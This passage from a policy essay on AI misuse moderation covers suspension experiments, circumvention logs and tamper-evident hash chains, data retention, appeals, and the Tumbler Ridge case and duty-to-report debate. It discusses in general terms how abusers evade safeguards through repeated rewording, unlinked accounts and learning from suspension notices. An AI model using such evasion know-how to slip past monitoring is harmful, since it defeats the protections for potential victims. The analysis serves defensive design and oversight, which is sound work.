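Removing a post seems to deter the poster less than threatening the account does. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) reproduces the abstract of a study in which researchers randomly reported hateful posts to Twitter. Reporting made removal more likely, but it did not change the posters' activity or their likelihood of posting hate again. The people they had attacked became more active, so moderation can help victims even when it does not change the offender's behaviour. Refusing an AI request is closer to removing a post than to suspending a user, which is one reason to doubt that refusals alone discourage anyone.

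*In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports the largest experiments on suspension itself, which compared suspensions of different lengths on the gaming platform Roblox in July and August 2024. Among 511,304 users with a first violation in the past month, half lost access for an hour and half for a day. The longer suspension reduced the share who broke the rules again during the study by 6.7%, from 27% to about 25%. Among 262,745 users with a second violation, a three-day suspension reduced that share by 8.1% compared with a one-day suspension, from 47% to about 43%.

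After three weeks, the reductions had shrunk to about 3% and 5%. These smaller reductions may not reflect deterrence, although Gleason and colleagues interpret them as a lasting effect. The researchers counted violations from the start of each suspension, so the totals include the time when people were locked out. One extra day is nearly 5% of three weeks, and two are nearly 10%, so the extra time locked out could alone explain both results. In the first experiment, people who offended again after a one-day suspension did so only about ten hours later on average than those who offended again after a one-hour suspension, although they had been locked out for 23 hours longer.

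The suspensions did not keep everyone off Roblox. After the shorter suspension ended but while the longer one was still running, reoffending among users serving the longer one was only 33% lower in the first experiment and 26% lower in the second. Their reoffending would have been close to zero if the suspension had kept them out, so Gleason and colleagues conclude that many probably switched to other accounts. Roblox grouped the accounts it believed belonged to one person, but it would have missed violations on accounts it could not link. If longer suspensions drove more people to such accounts, the true benefit was smaller than the measured one.

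In the first experiment, the longer suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% among people who had never broken a rule, but by only 4.4% among those with at least five past violations. First-time offenders may be easier to deter, or they may have fewer spare accounts. Either way, the result supports warning people early rather than relying on ever longer penalties for persistent abusers. Roblox excluded the most serious violations from the experiments, and every participant received some suspension, so they did not measure how much better a suspension works than no penalty.

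Suspension can also provoke people. *Badges, Bans and Building Better Behavior* (Mitch Daniels School of Management, 2026) describes a study of 34,258 users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In the six weeks after a first temporary ban, users posted about 12.7 more answers than the researchers would have expected without the ban, and those answers were shorter, more negative and less logical. Users whose contributions the site had publicly recognised instead posted less and wrote better answers. Zhihu did not assign the bans at random, so other differences between the users may explain part of this. Zhihu also displays bans publicly, which could embarrass people in a way that a private suspension from a chatbot would not.

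People use Twitter, Roblox and Zhihu for an audience or company, which they cannot easily take to a new account. Someone seeking prohibited answers from an AI system loses neither when suspended and can resume wherever a model will answer. Suspension may therefore work less well against determined AI abusers than against online bullies. Casual users might be easier to deter, because they type in private and may not realise that anyone is checking until they receive a first warning.

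A provider could test this by adapting the Roblox experiments. It could randomly assign users who commit minor violations to a one-day or three-day suspension, then count later violations across every account it can link to the same person. It should start counting for both groups on the fourth day, when everyone has access again, so that time spent suspended is not mistaken for deterrence. Reviewers would also have to read a sample of unflagged conversations, in case the users suspended for longer had only become better at avoiding the classifier.

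## Logging circumvention attempts: what to record and who may read it

A provider needs a record of what people tried if it wants to count violations or find out whether its suspensions work. A circumvention log is the part of the audit log that records attempts to get round a safeguard, whether or not they succeed. It differs from performance records, which cover slow answers and crashes, and from general usage data, such as how many questions students ask, which the biology company needs for billing.

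A circumvention log is more sensitive than billing or crash records, and fewer people should be able to open it, because somebody investigating abuse needs both the text and the account. Billing needs no text, and an engineer tracing a crash rarely needs to know who the user was. For operators, OpenAI similarly separates abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, from the data a feature must store to work.

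### Why failed attempts matter

Refused requests are worth logging, even though they have usually harmed nobody, because they help a reviewer find the attempts that worked. A successful attempt often isn't flagged, because the filter missed it. If an abuser gets 39 refusals in one evening and then stops, he may have given up, or his fortieth request may have worked.

Failed attempts are also evidence of intent. A person who asks once for something dangerous may be careless or curious, and one rewording proves little, since honest students also reword blocked questions. Someone who rewords the same request 39 times, each time changing whatever led to the last refusal, almost certainly knows that the assistant is not supposed to answer.

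The company can also learn which safeguard has started to let more attempts through. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts in a month. The model refuses 900, the output classifier blocks 99 of the rest, and one gets through. The next month, the model refuses only 600 of 1,000, the classifier blocks 396, and four get through. The rise from one success to four could be chance, but the fall in refusals from 90% to 60% is too large for that, so the engineers should repair the model rather than the classifier. They can train and test the repair on the failed attempts. These are mostly examples of what the safeguards already catch, so the engineers should add any successes that reviewers find later.

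### What an entry should contain

Suppose one of the abuser's requests takes him to the threshold of three flags in thirty days. A useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 02:14:07 | Whether all three flags fell within thirty days |
| Account | Code 7f3a, ordinary student access | Whether one account sent all three, and whether it belonged to an authorised tester |
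| Rule version | Classifier 4.2, flags at 80 or above | Why this score produced a flag |
| Score | 94 out of 100 | How strongly the classifier suspected misuse |
| Request | Full text, with the messages before it | Whether the suspicion was right |
| Response | Text of the refusal | Whether the user got anything dangerous |
| Action taken | Third flag, one-day suspension | Whether the penalty followed the rule |
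| Reviewer | Reviewer 12, 09:40, confirmed, with a reason | Who made the decision, and why |

Suppose a company suspends a user in March and he complains in June. By then, the company may have retrained its classifier and lowered the threshold for suspension to 70, so running the old request through the new classifier would not explain the March suspension. A log of the time, account, rule version, score and action is enough to check whether the company followed its own rule. Checking whether the rule gave the right result also requires the request and the response. The version number is useful only if the company has kept the old rule, and preferably the old classifier as well.

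*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions, is not enough when people and AI make decisions together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible or from oversight that nobody carried out. The word "confirmed" beside a reviewer's name does not show whether he read the conversation. A short reason for his decision and a record of which messages he opened would give a later investigator more evidence.

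### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A log is useful as evidence only if people can tell whether someone has changed it. In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems hash the whole entry, but a simpler calculation shows the principle. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry's score and keeps the last two digits, using zero as the previous fingerprint for the first entry.

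| Entry | Score | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The student asks about influenza | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. The abuser makes his request | 94 | 12 × 7 + 94 = 178 | 78 |
| 3. Another student asks about toxins | 35 | 78 × 7 + 35 = 581 | 81 |

Suppose the administrator is the abuser's friend and changes the score of 94 to 14. The second fingerprint should now be 98, but the log has 78. If he corrects that to 98, the third should be 21, but the log has 81. Deleting the second entry also leaves a mismatch, because the third fingerprint should then be 19.

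He could still recalculate every fingerprint from the change onwards. To detect this, the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody he cannot influence, such as the provider. If the provider holds 81 and the log ends in 21, someone has rewritten the log. With only two digits, about one altered log in a hundred would match by chance, but real hashes are long enough to make a chance match practically impossible.

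The chain does not help if the system never wrote the entry. If logging had been off during the abuser's request, the log would contain only the two students' questions, with fingerprints 12 and 19. The provider would also have received 19, so every check would pass. The setting that exempted Anthropic's contractors from its biology filters left this kind of gap, because it stopped the system from logging flags.

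To find missing entries, the company needs a count of requests from a separate system. If the provider bills it for 50,000 requests in a day and the log has 49,960 entries, forty are missing. This works only if the log has an entry for every request, though entries for harmless requests need only a number and a score. Neither the chain nor the count would reveal an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

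### Why administrators must not control their own records

The log should also record the administrator's own commands. Under separation of duties, another employee manages the log's storage, and that employee should not report to the administrator. The administrator must not control the logging setting either, or he could switch logging off before he acts. His account should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. When the log is unavailable, the system should reject his commands until the log is working again, but it can keep answering students.

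Access to the log also needs to be recorded. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company uses a "tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify" to record each time a reviewer opens a retained conversation.

Executives are harder to restrict because they can replace whoever looks after the log. Forethought recommends that AI developers make their security robust against their own senior executives. For a log, that means keeping a copy, or at least the fingerprints, outside the company. In July 2026, newspapers suing OpenAI asked for sanctions against it. CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* reports their allegation that the company deleted billions of potentially relevant ChatGPT conversations or made them unsearchable. An independent record of what the logs had contained would help settle whether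 this is true.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

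The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name, and "deployer" for whoever uses it. The biology company would be the assistant's provider, and a university would be a deployer. Answering questions about viruses would not normally make the assistant high-risk, but using it to grade students would.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Record-Keeping*, a set of compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, also lists this minimum. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Under both articles, the retention period must suit the system's purpose, but other laws, particularly on data protection, can override these requirements.

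The logging duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The two-person rule for face matches also starts on the earlier date. The amendment that set these dates entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

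Article 12 does not mention circumvention attempts or require tamper evidence. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use this log to find out which two people confirmed a mistaken face match.

### How long providers keep conversations

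OpenAI and Anthropic publish these rules for businesses that send requests directly to their models:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Up to 30 days | Not kept by default, but 30 days for its strongest models |
| Flagged requests | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to two years |
| Zero-retention contract | No prompts or answers kept, except images flagged as possible child abuse material | Nothing kept after the answer, except flagged conversations, for up to two years |

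For flagged consumer chats, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

The exceptions make "zero retention" a misleading name. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that it may keep flagged content even under a zero-retention contract. OpenAI can, after written notice, withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. The contract also covers only the provider's records. Microsoft tells customers of its own OpenAI service that an operator's application logs are separate. The biology company could have a zero-retention contract with its provider and still store everything the students write.

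### The case for keeping a history

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026 because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its examples include espionage, data extortion, and people who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds stolen logins, which are hard to detect without a record of how the account is normally used. OpenAI markets its system as more private than Anthropic's, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts the same premise and gives repeated probing of safeguards as an example.

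However, account-level monitoring may not need a very long history. Suppose the abuser needs forty forbidden answers, each request raises one flag, and three flags in thirty days suspend his account. To avoid suspension, he can send only two requests every thirty days, so he will need about nineteen months. By the earlier figures, he could finish the project without AI in sixty days. If the company deleted its records after one day, he could send two requests a day and finish in under three weeks.

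Keeping records for a month therefore helps a great deal against one person who uses a single account and needs many answers. It helps much less when requests are spread over accounts that nobody can link, or when no classifier flags the requests, and keeping records for longer would not by itself change that.

Longer retention also means keeping more innocent people's conversations. At fifty false flags a day, as in the earlier example, the biology company would hold about 1,500 wrongly flagged conversations if it kept them for thirty days, and about 36,500 if it kept them for two years.

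### Leaks, courts and dissidents

Anything a company stores can leak. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned in court that keeping logs for longer, especially chats that users had deleted, would create new risks of a breach. A leaked circumvention log would be particularly damaging because it would link people to their most suspicious requests, including the nurse's question about a lethal dose.

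Users may also object to the company's choice of who can read their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports an unproven allegation, made in a proposed class action, that staff at outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, including chats that users had deleted and OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. It did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

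Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI's general duty to keep new output ended on 26 September. The company still had to keep the output it had already set aside, except output from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts connected with websites that the publishers had identified.

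The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and OpenAI offered to search for the ones that involved their work, but the court ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI objected that anyone suing an AI company could now demand tens of millions of chats without narrowing them for relevance. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he thought the magistrate judge had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting use of the data. In March the magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in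 IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers had a legitimate reason to test OpenAI's account of what ChatGPT reproduced, and a search designed by OpenAI might have missed evidence. But most of the users had nothing to do with the case. Removing their names does not fully protect them, since a conversation about a rare illness in a small town can reveal who wrote it.

Governments could use the same records to watch dissidents. A circumvention log records attempts to get round whatever rules are in force. Where those rules forbid political criticism, someone who keeps rewording a question about a banned subject produces the same kind of entries as an abuser. Forethought warns that AI systems loyal to a leader could help a government carry out surveillance and target opponents. A log sorted by account and score would give such a government an initial list of people to watch or target.

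### Scores without text, sealed access and deletion dates

One compromise is to delete the text of requests and keep the classifier's scores. The company can still count flags and notice that refusals are falling. But it cannot tell from a score of 94 whether the request came from an abuser or a nurse, and engineers cannot use the score to fix the classifier. A high score for self-harm also reveals something private about the user. The company could reasonably keep scores for statistics, but it should not punish anyone based on a score after deleting the text.

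Another compromise is to keep the text but restrict who can read it. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read conversations kept under the 30-day rule, though a few approved reviewers can open them in some cases, such as after a flag. The biology company could add dual authorisation, so that no reviewer could browse alone. This protects users against curious staff, but a court can still order the company to disclose the text.

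Customers can instead hold the text or the encryption keys. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, automated systems examine related requests together, and OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. OpenAI can still act on the alert, and the customer can share the text to appeal. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must then provide staff to handle the alerts.

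Such arrangements suit a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee. They work badly for the biology company if the rogue administrator runs its alert queue, because he would receive the warnings about himself. The provider should therefore get at least a severity signal, and alerts about administrators should go to someone else at the company. Ordinary users get less from these designs. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

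Automatic deletion protects best against leaks and later court orders, because nobody can steal deleted records or force their disclosure. The New York Times case shows that a court can suspend automatic deletion, but this preserves only the records that still exist when the order arrives.

The company can delete the text of a request and keep its hash without breaking the hash chain, if it builds the chain from these hashes instead of the requests themselves. As with hashed email addresses, it should mix a secret into each hash so that nobody can recover the text by hashing guesses. It should give the user a copy of the secret and delete its own copy along with the text. A user who has saved her request can then prove that it is the text the company logged. The company should postpone deletion while an appeal is open, because the text may be the only evidence that can clear her.

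## Wrongful suspensions and missed dangers: appeals and reports to police

A provider that suspends people on evidence of misuse will punish some users who did nothing wrong, such as a nurse who asked about a lethal dose, and will fail to protect some people whom other users go on to hurt. With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

The wrongly suspended nurse knows she has lost her account and can complain. The victim of a missed danger has never seen the conversation and may not use AI at all, so people usually discover this mistake only after an attack.

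### Why a police report usually needs more proof

If a provider wrongly suspends a user, it can quickly restore its service. It cannot take back a report to the police, which gives a private conversation to officers who can search a home and detain whoever lives there.

The rule given earlier for suspensions also applies to reports. Either measure is justified when the probability that the user is dangerous exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm to an innocent user and *H* is the harm prevented. Suppose a wrongful suspension does 1 unit of harm, a wrongful report does 50, and either measure would prevent 100 units if the user were dangerous. Suspension is then justified above a probability of about 1%, and a report only above 33%.

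This comparison assumes that both measures prevent the same harm, which is most plausible when someone is dangerous because of the AI's help. A person who plans to shoot people with a gun they already own has little need for a chatbot. If suspending that person would prevent 5 units of harm and a police visit would prevent 1,000, the thresholds become 17% for the suspension and 5% for the report, so the provider would need less evidence to report the person than to suspend them.

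These figures are invented and omit wider harms, such as users who stop confiding in the chatbot. But they are a reason to decide separately whether to report a user to police, instead of treating a report as the last step after a warning, a suspension and a ban.

### Mistakes OpenAI has confirmed, and complaints it has not explained

On 5 June 2026 a fault at OpenAI "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to the company's notice, which the monitoring site Pulsetic copied in *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). OpenAI restored access and emailed the people affected. Pulsetic reports that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes.

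Later that month, OpenAI confirmed in *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) that a different fault had caused some users to lose a paid plan, which is not the same as being suspended.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) labels the complaints of November 2026 unverified. From 7 November, people said that OpenAI had closed their free, shared and $200-a-month accounts, in most cases without emailing them first. One developer reported losing years of saved chats.

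Some users also said that nobody had properly considered their appeals. *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning, even $200 Pro subscribers* (2026), an article on a site that reviews privacy software, cites one user who said that OpenAI rejected a first appeal within minutes and a second, detailed one in about a minute. OpenAI's support account told another user that it could not handle appeals on a public forum, and gave no reason for the closure. By 8 November the company had not explained the closures or said how many there were. Some of the closures may have been justified, and nothing shows that they had a common cause.

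To keep banned people out, a provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, and a wrong match punishes someone for a stranger's conduct. This may have happened to one user, who said OpenAI had closed their account for an alleged link to a banned account even though they had no other accounts.

### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic's published totals of bans, appeals and reversals give these rates:

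| Period | Bans that users appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, or about one in 270. The share of bans that were mistaken was probably at least close to that, because some innocent people never appeal and others lose their appeals. If the bans that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. That estimate is probably far too high, since a reseller with thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to contest each ban, whereas an innocent customer has a strong one.

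Appeals let a provider use its reviewers where they are most likely to find mistakes. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 11.4 million bans in that half-year would have taken about 1,800 full-time staff, while reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have taken about 63. A large provider can therefore afford to have a person read every appeal, even if a program made the original decision.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review in EU law

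Besides its rule on suspensions in Article 23, the EU's Digital Services Act gives suspended people three rights. Suppose a social network suspends the nurse for a week over a post about lethal doses.

Under Article 17, the network must give her a clear and specific statement of reasons, no later than the date the suspension starts. It has to include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
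- the facts the network relied on
- whether it used automated tools to find the post or make the decision
- the law or the contract term that she allegedly broke, and why the post broke it
- how she can challenge the decision

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the network, electronically and free of charge. The network must reverse its decision without undue delay if her complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means.

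If she loses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The network pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses if the body rules in her favour, and she does not pay the network's costs if it rules against her, unless she acted in manifest bad faith. The network must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding settlement, and either side can still go to court.

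Outside review is too slow to help with a one-week suspension, which will be over long before a decision. It is more useful for challenging a permanent ban or clearing a record that would make the next penalty longer.

Like Article 23, Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, so they normally don't apply to private conversations with a chatbot. Article 17 covers every hosting service, meaning any service that stores information for its users, and a chatbot that saves conversations arguably qualifies. But Article 17 applies only when the provider acts because of information the user supplied, so it might not cover someone banned for living in an unsupported country.

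### Explaining a decision without teaching evasion

A full explanation of a suspension can help an abuser. If he made 40 attempts and the biology company lists the 39 its classifier flagged, he can work out which one it missed. If the company tells him how it connected his new account to his old one, he will know what to change next time.

Without an explanation, the nurse cannot defend herself, because she does not know whether to explain a question about painkillers, report a stolen password or point out that her sister uses the same computer. Most of what she needs to know is about her own conduct rather than the company's methods. The company could tell her that it suspended her for a week because of questions on 3 March about lethal doses, quote one of them, and name the rule it applied. It can leave out the classifier's score, the threshold and the other flagged messages. An abuser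 learns little from seeing one of his own requests, especially if the assistant refused it at the time.

Article 17 allows this kind of compromise. The statement it requires must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must let the user challenge the decision effectively. That wording lets a provider withhold a threshold, but a notice that mentions only "a violation of our policies" would hardly meet the requirement.

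If a company has wrongly linked someone to a banned user, it could let her prove who she is. Quoting a message would not help her, because the evidence is about somebody else's account. If the banned account belonged to a different verified person, she can refute the link by showing identification, without learning how the company made it. If the company never verified the banned person, her passport proves much less, and a reviewer from outside the company could examine the full evidence on her behalf. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer sees secret evidence and argues for a person who may receive only a summary.

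A one-day suspension hardly justifies an outside reviewer, but a permanent ban may. Users should be able to download their own work after either. OpenAI lets users export their chats before it closes an account, but they have to be logged in to do it, according to *ChatGPT is deactivating accounts without warning*. A company could still allow exports from a locked account. This would not help an abuser misuse the model again, although the company might have to withhold any dangerous answers he had already obtained.

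### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that appeared to break the company's rules. Human reviewers then considered whether the account had broken them and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that the company closed the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for reporting to the police.

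The user continued on a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned people who return, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered the second account and gave it to them.

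Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town that spring. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting, including students and teachers, filed complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The government of British Columbia sued later that month. The province wants OpenAI to pay its recovery costs and a court to order changes to how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

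The two sides agree that OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. They disagree about much of the rest:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewers find? | A breach of its rules, but no credible and imminent planning | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| What did the safety team recommend? | No public account of the team's advice in its letter to Canada | That OpenAI alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) |
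| Who decided against a report? | Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was not involved | Lehane or someone under him overruled the team, and Altman approved |
| Did public relations influence the decision? | No | Yes |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the investigators and lawyers who handle these cases report to him rather than to Lehane. The thirty complaints make their allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it at first hand.

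The plaintiffs in the lawsuits also object to the chatbot's answers. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, explains that they consider ChatGPT a defective product, designed to accept and reinforce a user's violent thinking. If they are right, reporting the user would have dealt with only part of the problem.

OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the victims' lawsuits. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, counted dozens of motions. According to Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the company's lawyers argued that any case belongs in British Columbia. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, defended suing in California, arguing that OpenAI made the alleged decision at its headquarters there.

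The conversations should settle some of the dispute. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reported Sharma's statement that OpenAI had refused to give them to the province. OpenAI then asked the court to keep them sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. She reasoned that OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons for secrecy, and that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

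### The argument for a duty to report

The strongest claim against OpenAI can be set out in four premises:

1. OpenAI saw a serious threat.
2. It could judge how serious the threat was.
3. A report would probably have helped.
4. A company that can probably prevent deaths by making a report ought to make it, unless reporting would do more harm than good.

If all four are true, OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025. A general duty would require other providers to do the same in similar cases.

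OpenAI admits part of the first premise, that its system detected the account and people reviewed it, but not that the reviewers saw a serious threat. A user can break a rule on violent content without planning to hurt anyone, and the released conversations may show whether that was the case here.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under its current rules if the account were discovered today. The reviewers therefore had enough information to justify a report under a workable standard, but in June 2025 they were applying a stricter one.

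A sceptic can object that OpenAI has the benefit of hindsight, and that anyone can design a test that would have caught a known killer. The strength of this objection depends on when OpenAI changed its rules. O'Leary wrote in February that the company had started working on them with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when they took effect and got no answer. If OpenAI had already relaxed the standard before the shooting, it could have rechecked recently banned accounts against it.

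The third premise is the hardest to establish. Eight months passed between the ban and the killings. After a report, police might have spoken to the family, looked for weapons or arranged psychiatric help, or they might have found too little to act on. 정 lists this among the points nobody has yet proved, along with how specific the conversations were and who made the decision. But the argument requires only a reasonable chance of prevention. If a report had a 10% chance of stopping the eight murders, it would have saved 0.8 lives on average.

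The ban did little to make up for the lack of a report to police. It showed the user that OpenAI had noticed her, and the company lost sight of her activity when she carried on in another account it did not know about. Before closing an account in a borderline case, a provider should therefore decide whether to report the user.

The fourth premise is a moral claim that the law has only partly adopted. US law usually does not require people to warn strangers about someone else's plans. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which the California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A chatbot company has no such professional relationship with its users, but many of them confide in the chatbot as they might in a therapist.

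In a separate case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder to argue that OpenAI could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because people at the company had reviewed the account. 정 also points out that a company's own threshold does not determine what the law requires, so a court could find that OpenAI followed its rules but that the rules were too lax.

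Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime need only be likely, which is a looser test than "credible and imminent planning". Like Article 17, this duty clearly covers social networks and arguably covers chatbots that save conversations.

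### Objections to a duty to report

A duty to report dangerous users to police would produce false reports. Even a fairly accurate classifier flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones, and many of the harmless people are writing fiction, joking or working through anger. A penalty for failing to report would push companies to report doubtful cases, and police could miss a real threat among thousands of poor leads.

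Supporters can reply that people, rather than classifiers, should make the final decision, and that a law could require a report only when a trained reviewer finds a specific threat. But a test that narrow misses people who never mention a target or a date. OpenAI made its criteria more flexible for this reason, and flexible criteria will also catch more innocent people. A law could at least avoid adding to the pressure by protecting a company from liability when its reviewers decided carefully, even if they turned out to be wrong.

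A police visit can also do serious harm. Officers may misread a person in a mental health crisis, or tell a parent what a teenager had told only a chatbot. Suppose a provider reports 1,000 users a year, 20 of whom would otherwise each kill one person, and the police stop five of them. The visits would have to kill about one in 200 of the 980 harmless people for deaths alone to cancel the benefit. The real death rate seems likely to be much lower in most countries, so the case against reporting depends mainly on how many people suffer lesser harms, such as a forced stay in hospital or the loss of a job.

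The 2% share of dangerous people in that example is a guess. If the share were 0.02%, the police would stop one killing every twenty years on average, and would make nearly 20,000 visits to harmless people in that time. This makes the quality of the review very important. Where a mental health team exists, sending it instead of armed officers would also reduce the harm.

The same duty is far more dangerous under a government that treats dissent as a crime. China already requires providers to report users' illegal activity, and its rules on AI content cover political speech. A democratic country could limit the duty to threats against life, but a global provider would still have to decide whether to obey broader laws in other countries.

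People with violent thoughts may also keep them private if they fear being reported, and so miss a response that might have calmed them or directed them to help. Some evidence for this comes from therapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that US state laws requiring therapists to warn of threats increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested that the laws might lead patients and therapists to avoid treatment, or to avoid discussing violent thoughts.

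That is one study of a different relationship, and a chatbot may be a much worse confidant than a therapist. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases allege that ChatGPT made the user's violent thinking worse. If so, she and her victims might have been better off had she never confided in it. A provider can also limit the damage by stating clearly what it reports, so that people who are only angry or depressed know it will not call the police about them.

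정 objects that once a provider looks for dangerous conversations, a court may hold it responsible for what it finds, so it can face more liability than a competitor that never looked. If the law punishes companies only for what they knew, they have a reason to know less, and could cut their review teams, delete records sooner or offer more services whose conversations they cannot read.

Requiring providers to look for threats would remove this incentive but greatly reduce users' privacy. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation for services to monitor what they store. US law likewise does not require providers to search for child sexual abuse material, though they must report any they find. A milder remedy is to treat a company as careless if it deliberately switches off a reasonable safety check to avoid learning of threats. Courts would then judge how the company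 designed its monitoring as well as how it responded to each flag.

정 notes that under Korean law a company risks a negligence claim if it stays silent about a threat and a privacy dispute if it hands over a conversation. He recommends that companies agree in advance who decides whether to report and how to weigh a threat's target, details and timing, and that they keep an unalterable record of each decision. If OpenAI has such a record for June 2025, it could show whether the safety team recommended a report and who rejected it.

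### What OpenAI and Canada have changed

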